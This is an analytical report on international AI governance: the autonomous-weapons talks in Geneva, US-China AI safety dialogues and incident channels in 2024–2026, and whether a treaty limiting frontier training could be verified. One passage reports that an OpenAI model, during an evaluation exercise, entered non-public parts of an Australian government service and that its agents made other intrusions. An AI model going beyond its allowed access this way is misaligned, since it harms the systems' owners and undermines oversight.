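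### Did the majority move anyone?

The United States moved slightly in Geneva. It began the week asking for five years of work on optional guidelines and ended it by accepting two years of work on an instrument that could become binding. Pressure from about 100 governments may have contributed, which is consistent with reports that American diplomats wanted to avoid a collapse of the talks. But the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028, so it accepted a shorter timetable and gave up some control over the agenda without agreeing to any limits on the weapons themselves.

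Russia's reason for letting the mandate through is less clear. It could have ended the expert talks and had shown all week that it was willing to obstruct. It may have held back because supporters could take the negotiations elsewhere. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a forum for negotiations if the CCW could not agree. By allowing two more years of talks in Geneva, Russia may have delayed talks in the General Assembly, where it had no veto. No public evidence shows what Russia was thinking, but this reasoning would resemble that of the United States in 2007, when Norway's talks on cluster munitions prompted it to negotiate in the CCW.

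If this is right, the threat of negotiating in another forum did more than disapproval to keep Russia in the talks. That threat will weaken if supporters never carry it out. They have waited through more than a decade of discussions, and cautious governments can now cite the new mandate as a respectable reason to wait until 2028.

Consensus has occasionally produced a ban. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, and all five permanent members later accepted the protocol. No army depended on these lasers, and the parties acted before anyone had used them widely. Autonomous weapons are already much harder to give up. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference, and armies in Ukraine have a strong incentive to use drones that keep working when the enemy jams the operator's signal. The CCW banned blinding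 lasers but has so far failed to ban autonomous weapons under the same decision rule, which suggests that a weapon's military value matters more than the forum.

A negotiation in the General Assembly would at least show which governments want a treaty enough to write one without the main military powers. Some Cyprus Mail interviewees, including former military officials, said states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Britain and France seem the most likely great powers to join a treaty negotiated this way. They eventually joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which they had no power to veto, and they endorsed all four voluntary texts on military AI. But both were reportedly among the governments resisting a binding agreement in Geneva, and Russia's war in Ukraine has made European armies more interested in autonomous drones than they were in keeping cluster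 bombs.

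## Where have the United States and China engaged on AI safety?

The United States and China have both endorsed general statements on AI safety in large forums, but their few bilateral arrangements came from direct talks. AI safety here means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse it to build biological weapons or the system escapes its operators' control. China has accepted direct talks with the United States on AI safety, though it mostly avoided them on nuclear limits. At the UN, the United States has taken a position on AI safety that almost no other country shares.

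None of the steps in this table is legally binding.

| Date | Forum | Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Study the risks of the most advanced AI together | Joined | Joined |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly | Promote safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Joined |
| May 2024 | Direct talks, Geneva | None | Took part | Took part |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Work out shared thresholds for severe risks | Joined | Attended, did not join |
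| July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Help poorer countries build and use AI | Joined | Led |
| November 2024 | Leaders' meeting, Lima | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Joined | Joined |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Refused | Joined |
| July 2025 | Proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation | Cooperate on AI development and rules | Did not support it | Proposed it |
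| August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | No recorded vote | No recorded vote |
| February 2026 | UN General Assembly | Appoint the panel's 40 members | Voted against | Voted for |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit | Cooperate voluntarily on secure and trustworthy AI | Joined | Joined |
| May 2026 | Leaders' meeting, Beijing | Open a government dialogue on AI | Joined | Joined |
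| September 2026 | Leaders' meeting, Washington | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Joined | Joined |
| November 2026 | Leaders' meeting, Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in major military operations | Announced it | Confirmed only that AI should stay under human control |

### Four AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised little beyond joint research and further meetings. On the second day, a smaller group of mostly allied governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

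At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a more specific promise. They agreed to work out shared thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. One example was a model that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. China attended the summit but did not endorse the ministers' statement, although Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed separate safety commitments alongside American developers.

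At the Paris summit in February 2025, the two powers swapped roles. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement that covered severe risks much less than the Bletchley text did. The United States refused, and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement neglected national security.

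A year later in Delhi, the same American administration joined China in endorsing a declaration that more than 80 countries accepted. A change of president, which altered American policy on landmines and autonomous weapons, cannot explain this reversal. A weaker text and a friendlier host seem to have mattered more than the number of countries or any delayed pressure from the majority in Paris. The Delhi text relied on voluntary initiatives, and the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States had also agreed the outline of a trade deal with India earlier that month, which gave it a reason not to embarrass the host.

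### Votes at the United Nations

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI. The United States drafted it, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. The Chinese text called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Beijing could later quote against American restrictions on chip sales.

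Each power had therefore accepted a text written by its rival. But China would not endorse the American declaration on military AI, so authorship probably matters less when a text does not cover weapons and calls for little change.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote, neither of which can make rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who produce an annual report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report cannot prescribe policy, and no country can have more than two nationals on the panel. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026.

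The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American representative called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

This was an unusually easy test for the isolation argument. The panel could only write reports, nearly all of Washington's friends supported it, and the vote was public. The United States still voted no, which suggests that it objects to the UN as a forum for AI, whatever the UN proposes. President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

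### China's proposed organisation

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it has also proposed an organisation of its own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China suggested basing in the city. Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, so American support was unlikely from the start.

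China has practical reasons to prefer both settings. Many developing countries want cheaper access to AI, and they have most of the votes in the General Assembly. China could influence the staff and agenda of an organisation based in Shanghai. Neither setting would oblige it to slow its own developers, and influential Chinese experts oppose a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

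China's enthusiasm for the UN is weak evidence that it would accept limits there, because the UN texts it has supported gave it allies and required little of it. It has not yet had to vote on a text that would restrain a Chinese laboratory.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the risks of advanced AI and accused China of misusing the technology. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

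The United States and China seem to have disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Washington wanted to discuss technical dangers and treated export controls as a separate matter of national security. Beijing saw little reason to discuss the dangers of AI while Washington was trying to deny it the necessary chips. This dispute had little to do with the size of the forum, and adding other governments would not have settled it.

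Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. This lends some support to the isolation argument, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. But two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which included the same principle.

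China probably gave up very little by committing to human control of nuclear launches in the Lima statement, since there was no public sign that it planned to let a machine decide on one. The statement also did not define human control, so a president could comply by approving a computer's recommendation within seconds, and it included no way to check compliance.

### A dialogue run by economic officials

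Trump and Xi revived the direct talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. This time economic officials took charge. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade talks with Washington, led the first session that September, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not discussed. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of US-China economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

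This arrangement avoided the problem that had spoiled the Geneva meeting, at least for a while. The AI dialogue could leave chips out because Chinese negotiators could raise them with the same American officials elsewhere in the consultations. But the arrangement also made people whose main job was to protect a trade truce responsible for a subject that needed engineers, intelligence officers and soldiers.

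Five days later, Xi visited Washington, and the leaders agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also promised another exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue in its statement. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both leaders chose that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

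The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such communication could eventually matter more than the AI channel, because an officer who sees a strange intrusion into a military network may have to react before anyone knows whether AI caused it.

### What an incident channel would need

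If an American company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. A warning from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack, but only if the company noticed the breach and quickly told the US government, and the warning reached someone in Beijing with the authority to act on it.

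EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not publicly specified who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whose article it cites, thinks that without shared criteria a technical accident could still look like an attack.

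A warning also has to be believable. A government that had deliberately attacked its rival could use the same channel to call the attack an accident. Sharing some technical evidence would help, but it might reveal how a company's models work or how an intelligence agency detects intrusions. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

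Some Chinese proposals are more specific than the official texts. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by a Chinese commentary account that spoke to people involved in the negotiations, wants the two countries to:

- agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what information to share;
- set consequences for failing to report;
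- let more countries have a say.

According to the account, a source on the Chinese negotiating side said that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to take up concrete questions in November. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should align their definitions of AI accidents. On this subject, Chinese experts seem more willing to discuss binding procedures than slowing development.

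### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China would advance their AI dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the dialogue's aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects.

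Trump and Xi met on 19 November, before their three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later in the interview that no major operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times reported all three remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

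"Any military decisions" covers more than "major military actions." The first phrase would include a drone's choice of which truck to hit. The second might be satisfied if a general approved an offensive and left every later choice of target to software, conduct that many governments in Geneva want to regulate. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only the whole operation. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

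VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement issued after the talks. The Chinese account is much vaguer and mentions no limit on weapons. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi had made much the same remark about human control in Washington two months earlier, so on the Chinese account he may have promised nothing new.

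Bessent may have described a real oral agreement accurately. He attended the meeting, and China has not publicly contradicted him in the accounts published since. But a finance minister's television interview is a poor record of a military commitment, and China can later deny having made the commitment without retracting any published statement. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

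Trump gave another, different account of the result. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump named no specific rule, but he was willing to discuss regulation with Xi after rejecting it at the UN.

### Did the November session take place?

There is no public confirmation that the dialogue session planned for November happened, and it probably did not take place as a separate, announced meeting.

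Official signals had been vague since the autumn. On 8 October a Bloomberg journalist asked the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the journalist to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On 21 November United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. On 24 November an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as set for that month.

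No announcement seems to have followed. On 3 December, The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up AI meeting during the Shenzhen summit.

Other talks from the same period are much better documented. Officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If the two governments had held an AI session that week, they would have had the same reasons to publicise it. They might have met quietly, as their nuclear officials did earlier in the year, but the AI dialogue was partly meant to show that rivals could cooperate.

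The governments could also claim that the leaders' conversation counted as the promised exchange. Bessent had said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, and AI came up there. That would satisfy the wording of the September agreement without producing any of the definitions the incident channel needs.

### Did fear of isolation play a part?

Isolation explains very little of the engagement between the United States and China. The two governments made the May, September and November agreements with each other, and no majority of countries was demanding that they talk. The United States did face a majority over the UN panel, and it voted against the panel.

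American conduct runs against the argument. On AI, the United States prefers to deal with China in private and seems not to mind being isolated. Direct talks let it negotiate from what it considers a position of strength, while in the General Assembly it has only one vote, whatever its lead in AI. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more freedom to approve the discussions.

China's direct talks with the United States are consistent with its support for the UN, because the UN gives it a sympathetic majority and direct talks give it recognition as one of the two leading AI powers. It took a similar view of nuclear diplomacy in Shenzhen, where it hosted a three-way meeting at which no one asked for limits. Washington has not demanded a cap on Chinese computing power. Such a demand would show whether Beijing values direct talks on AI for their own sake.

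### Were the agreements simply cheap?

A much better explanation is that this engagement required little of either government. A government can set up a channel and never use it, or attend a dialogue and reveal nothing. Pentagon policy has called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force since 2012, so the weaker version of Bessent's pledge would have required little of American commanders. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

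But both powers have also refused agreements that required little of them. The Paris statement was not binding, and the UN panel can only publish reports. China missed a similarly undemanding opportunity in Seoul in May 2024. If low demands were enough, both governments would have joined nearly everything in the table. Low demands seem to have made agreement possible in 2026, but something else must explain why the two presidents wanted one.

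### Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring them together?

AI incidents probably influenced what the governments discussed. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI acknowledged this and other intrusions by its agents. Similar behaviour on a Chinese network could start a crisis. Three months after the Australian intrusion, Bessent proposed an alert system for roughly this kind of incident.

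That incident cannot have played a larger role, because Trump and Xi had agreed to open the dialogue in May, a month before it happened. Earlier worries about what the newest models could do may have prompted the agreement, but then it is odd that follow-up was so slow that the two governments had published no definition of an incident by early December.

Slow progress on the AI channel is not conclusive evidence of failure. Washington and Moscow took about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis to open their hotline, even though they were more frightened than Washington and Beijing were in 2026. The AI channel is also technically harder to use, because a serious AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch.

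### How much did the wider bargain matter?

The leaders' wider bargain best explains the timing. The September agreement on AI was part of a package with a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders also worked on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. They met three times in 2026 before December and needed results to announce at each summit. An agreement on AI sounded important and threatened neither country's exporters.

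China had another reason to be agreeable in Shenzhen. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies could otherwise rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing's warmth towards Trump as an attempt to prevent more restrictions. Talking to him about AI safety fitted that aim, and refusing would have given an argument to officials in Washington who wanted stricter controls.

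This explanation also accounts for the lack of follow-up. The presidents could benefit politically as soon as they announced a dialogue, but the tedious work of defining an incident would help them only if something later went wrong. Farm trade offered Trump more immediate rewards after his party's losses in the midterm elections. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought agriculture was easier to advance than AI and could build trust between the two sides.

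Coal and tariffs are only part of the explanation. They cannot explain why the two governments chose an incident channel over some other harmless promise, and Biden and Xi reached the Lima understanding when relations were much worse. Officials on both sides may sincerely fear an AI accident and be using the trade talks because those are the only channel their leaders care about. If the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and the AI meetings continue, that would be good evidence that they are sincere. But China dropped nuclear talks over arms for Taiwan, which is a reason to expect the AI meetings to end with the truce.

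## Would the isolation argument hold for a binding AI safety agreement?

Fear of isolation might help bring the United States and China into an agreement to report serious AI incidents, but it is very unlikely to make either limit the training of its most advanced models. A large forum can change a great power's decision only if standing alone would hurt it more than joining. Limits on training would hurt both powers a great deal, and several features of AI make such limits easier to refuse than limits on weapons.

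### How AI differs from weapons

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement without either country would achieve very little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns AI far better than people at all mental tasks could wipe out humanity. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

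This makes isolation less damaging as long as both powers refuse, since they share the blame and nobody can usefully go ahead without them. Unlike a partial landmine ban, a limit on training among countries with no leading developers would restrain almost nobody. Most governments could vote for it without giving anything up, so its supporters could easily assemble a large majority, but Washington and Beijing would find that majority easy to dismiss. If one of the two accepted the limit, the other would become the only real obstacle, and isolation would become much more damaging to it. But neither wants to go first, because a limit harms a country most when its main rival stays out.

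The race between the United States and China also gives both more to lose by joining. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, estimates that China is about eight months behind and thinks its government cares more about closing that gap than about AI safety. Under a limit, the United States could lose its lead and China could lose its chance to catch up. Who would lose more depends on the terms. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. But it would also let companies keep using the models they already have, so China could complain that the treaty froze an American advantage. Chinese strategists have long made that complaint about nuclear arms control.

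The loss could be much smaller for AI, because a system that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it, while a weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies. Leaders who were convinced of this would want a limit whatever other governments thought of them. Scher and colleagues rely on this argument much more than on isolation. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act, though they concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. President Trump still did not sound convinced in November 2026, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

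Unlike nuclear weapons, the most advanced AI models belong to companies, and some of these companies would like a limit that also binds their competitors. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Such support would reduce the domestic opposition an American president had to overcome, though companies that expected to win the race would presumably lobby against him.

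Private ownership probably also makes isolation less damaging for a government, because it can say that the decisions belong to companies it does not control. Beijing would find that excuse harder to use because it has broad authority over technology companies, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

### Can anyone check a limit on training?

Naval treaties limited ships by tonnage. *AI Dialogue with China*, by the free-market American think tank R Street, says AI has no equivalent measure. Scher and colleagues propose measuring AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Their treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

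Each H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second, so the largest unmonitored group of chips would take about two years to reach the limit, even at full speed:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

Training a model faster would take more chips, which are harder to hide. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, several researchers estimate that training a model well beyond today's leading ones would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. They say inspectors could still miss a small model trained on a single computer.

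However, the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach the same ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations using a hundredth of the computing after a little over four years, and 16 H100s could do that work in about a week. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. To enforce this, governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, so R Street's doubts seem justified for research even if they are too strong for large training runs.

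Weak verification raises the loss from joining, because a state that keeps its word may fall behind one that cheats. It also makes refusal less isolating, because a reluctant power has a respectable reason to stay out. Strong verification raises the loss from joining because it is intrusive. Under the draft, developers would have to show inspectors all their code and training data for any monitored run, and China resisted much less intrusive checks in the test ban talks.

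### Speed, chips and markets

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. A government that accepts a limit on AI has to guess what the technology will look like years later, which raises the loss from joining. Easy withdrawal can reduce that loss. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting members leave with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and members would want to be free of the limit before an outsider that had started building could overtake them. About seven in ten of the 86 earlier agreements in Finke's comparison set longer notice periods.

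Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Their terms would make it harder for members to leave, but a reluctant power would be much more likely to sign an agreement with Finke's terms.

Most countries had little to offer a nuclear power except approval, but they have more to bargain with in AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Other countries have customers, electricity or land for data centres. If countries withheld these from a government that refused an agreement, they could add a material penalty to their disapproval.

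So far the United States has used much of this leverage against China. A rule it announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Outsiders' leverage therefore increases the harm from isolation more for China than for the United States. But a country that already cannot buy the best chips has less to lose by refusing to join an agreement.

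Disapproval itself might matter less as AI improves. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply with a limit mainly to protect their reputations, since they would face only minor material penalties. But reputation is worth more while countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, and Finke is unsure whether those gains will continue. A government whose AI systems could supply nearly everything it needed might not care much what its former trading partners thought.

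### Reporting incidents and limiting training

These differences matter much less for a promise to report AI incidents than for a promise to limit training.

| | Reporting serious incidents | Limiting the most advanced training |
|---|---|---|
| What a government promises | To warn others quickly when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm | To stop its companies from training models beyond an agreed point |
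| What it needs at home | A law that makes companies report, and experts who can judge the reports | A register of large groups of chips, inspectors, and power to stop training and research |
| What it gives up | Some secrecy, and some embarrassment | Profits, research and possibly its position in the race |
| What happens if its rival cheats | It misses some warnings | It may fall too far behind to recover |
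| How well others can check | Badly, if the company keeps quiet | Fairly well for chips, badly for research |

According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the United States and China have already agreed in principle to give each other notice, and Bessent said in November 2026 that their planned channel would let either side warn the other promptly.

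The main obstacles are now domestic. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's. In China, several ministries and agencies share oversight, and no central body specialises in AI safety. An international deadline might help supporters of a US reporting law, but Congress would still have to pass it, whichever forum is chosen.

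Because a great power would lose little by accepting a notification requirement, pressure from a large majority might be enough to persuade it. An encouraging precedent is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, which governments adopted only five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The convention left reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. But a small loss doesn't guarantee success, since the United States voted against a UN panel on AI that can only write reports.

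A large forum can also make the promise itself harder to accept. An incident report may reveal how to break into a network or defeat a model's safeguards. A government might share this in confidence with one rival but would be foolish to share it with 190 governments. Negotiators could avoid this problem by publicly agreeing on a duty to report while letting states share the details only with those at risk.

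Limits on training, by contrast, would require governments to forbid new work on a scale that their companies have already passed. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than the 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues would allow, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained one of them with about three times that limit. In the earlier invented calculation, a state facing a loss this large would stay out even if every other UN member supported the agreement.

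OpenAI's proposal might be easier to accept. Its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. A company could therefore keep advancing by making its models easier to monitor. But governments would have to trust each other's companies to measure honestly how well they can monitor their models, and OpenAI addressed its proposal to other developers, which cannot sign treaties.

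### Four designs for an agreement

The proposals for bringing the two powers together differ mainly in who decides and what happens to countries that stay out.

| Design | Who decides | What the forum could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US-Chinese core that later admits others | The two governments | Keep other states from blocking the text, and give China equal rank | Whether either power wants a limit |
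| A UN-led process | All UN members, by vote if necessary | Make refusal public, and give countries without AI developers a say | Whether the United States or China ratifies |
| A club with access to technology | Whoever controls the chips, models or markets | Make it materially worse to stay out | A rival's suspicion that the club exists to contain it |
| Direct talks beside large meetings | The two governments | Let leaders and officials meet more often and with less fuss | What happens when they quarrel over something else |

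#### A US-Chinese core

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first. Both would have to approve every new policy, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that managed the details. Scher and colleagues wanted a small council because the rules would need frequent changes. They also expected nearly all other countries to follow once the two leaders in AI had agreed.

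That resembles the private bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would leave other members with less influence than they had in 1968. They could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. A French company would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. France refused for more than two decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it saw as a superpower duopoly, and this arrangement would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful countries would join only if the agreement suited their interests.

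The draft relies on coercion to deal with countries that don't join. Members would deny them AI chips and, as a last resort, could use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop them from building superintelligence. This would put far more pressure on a smaller country than a hostile UN vote would. Coercion would be of little use against the United States or China, since attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war.

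In one hypothetical path the authors describe, Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential details of their data centres and notify each other of large training runs, and only after that would they adopt limits. The order makes sense, because each side would concede little in the early steps and would learn what the other can verify. But a government could stop after the easy steps and still claim to be cooperating.

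#### A UN-led process

Several world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but said practical solutions were urgently needed. More than 30 political leaders have also endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr.

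The best argument for the UN is that uncontrolled AI would endanger countries that have no part in building it, so they should have a say in the rules. The isolation argument also works best in the General Assembly, because neither power has a veto there and a recorded vote would show who refused. A vote on limits would be the first real test of China's support for the UN.

It seems clear that the United States would refuse to join, since Trump opposes global regulation of AI. If the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty anyway, most of the countries that joined would have no leading AI developers, much as the members of the nuclear weapons ban have no nuclear weapons.

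Taiwan would also be a problem, because it isn't a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A UN treaty could do the same if China accepted it.

#### A club with access to technology

A club can reward its members in ways that an arms treaty usually cannot, so a reluctant state has more to lose if others go ahead without it. A country shut out of a chip or AI club, for example, may fall behind.

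Isolation of this kind already exists on a small scale. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in software. Instead of releasing the model publicly, it let selected organisations use it to protect their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the programme has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

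Governments have formed clubs too. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Singapore was among them, and the next day Washington announced the rule that requires licences to ship chips there. A government deciding whether to accept safety rules in return for technology would have noticed that membership did little to protect Singapore from export restrictions.

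China would probably see an American-led club as containment, whatever its safety rules were. Membership might still attract China if it came with the chips China wants, but few in Washington would offer them. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all oppose such a trade.

LaForge and Orr propose a club of countries that could put pressure on the United States as well. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developers had passed independent audits and tests before release. They want these countries to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The rules would apply to companies directly, so neither the United States nor China would have to sign. The plan's weak point is that companies could follow the rules for the products they sell while training much more powerful models for their own use.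 Washington could also threaten members with tariffs or restrict their access to chips, as it did with Singapore.

The researchers in Mint would go further and stop production of chips that can train new models, while allowing chips that only run approved ones. They think such a pause could last a decade or more. The supply chain has so few sources that a few countries could do much of this. But several of them are close American allies and would be unlikely to stop selling to American companies without Washington's consent.

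#### Direct talks beside large meetings

At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation in front of the other leaders and, by Bessent's account, discussed military AI with Xi privately the same day. The Straits Times reported that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong, and summits that both presidents attend anyway are a convenient way to form one.

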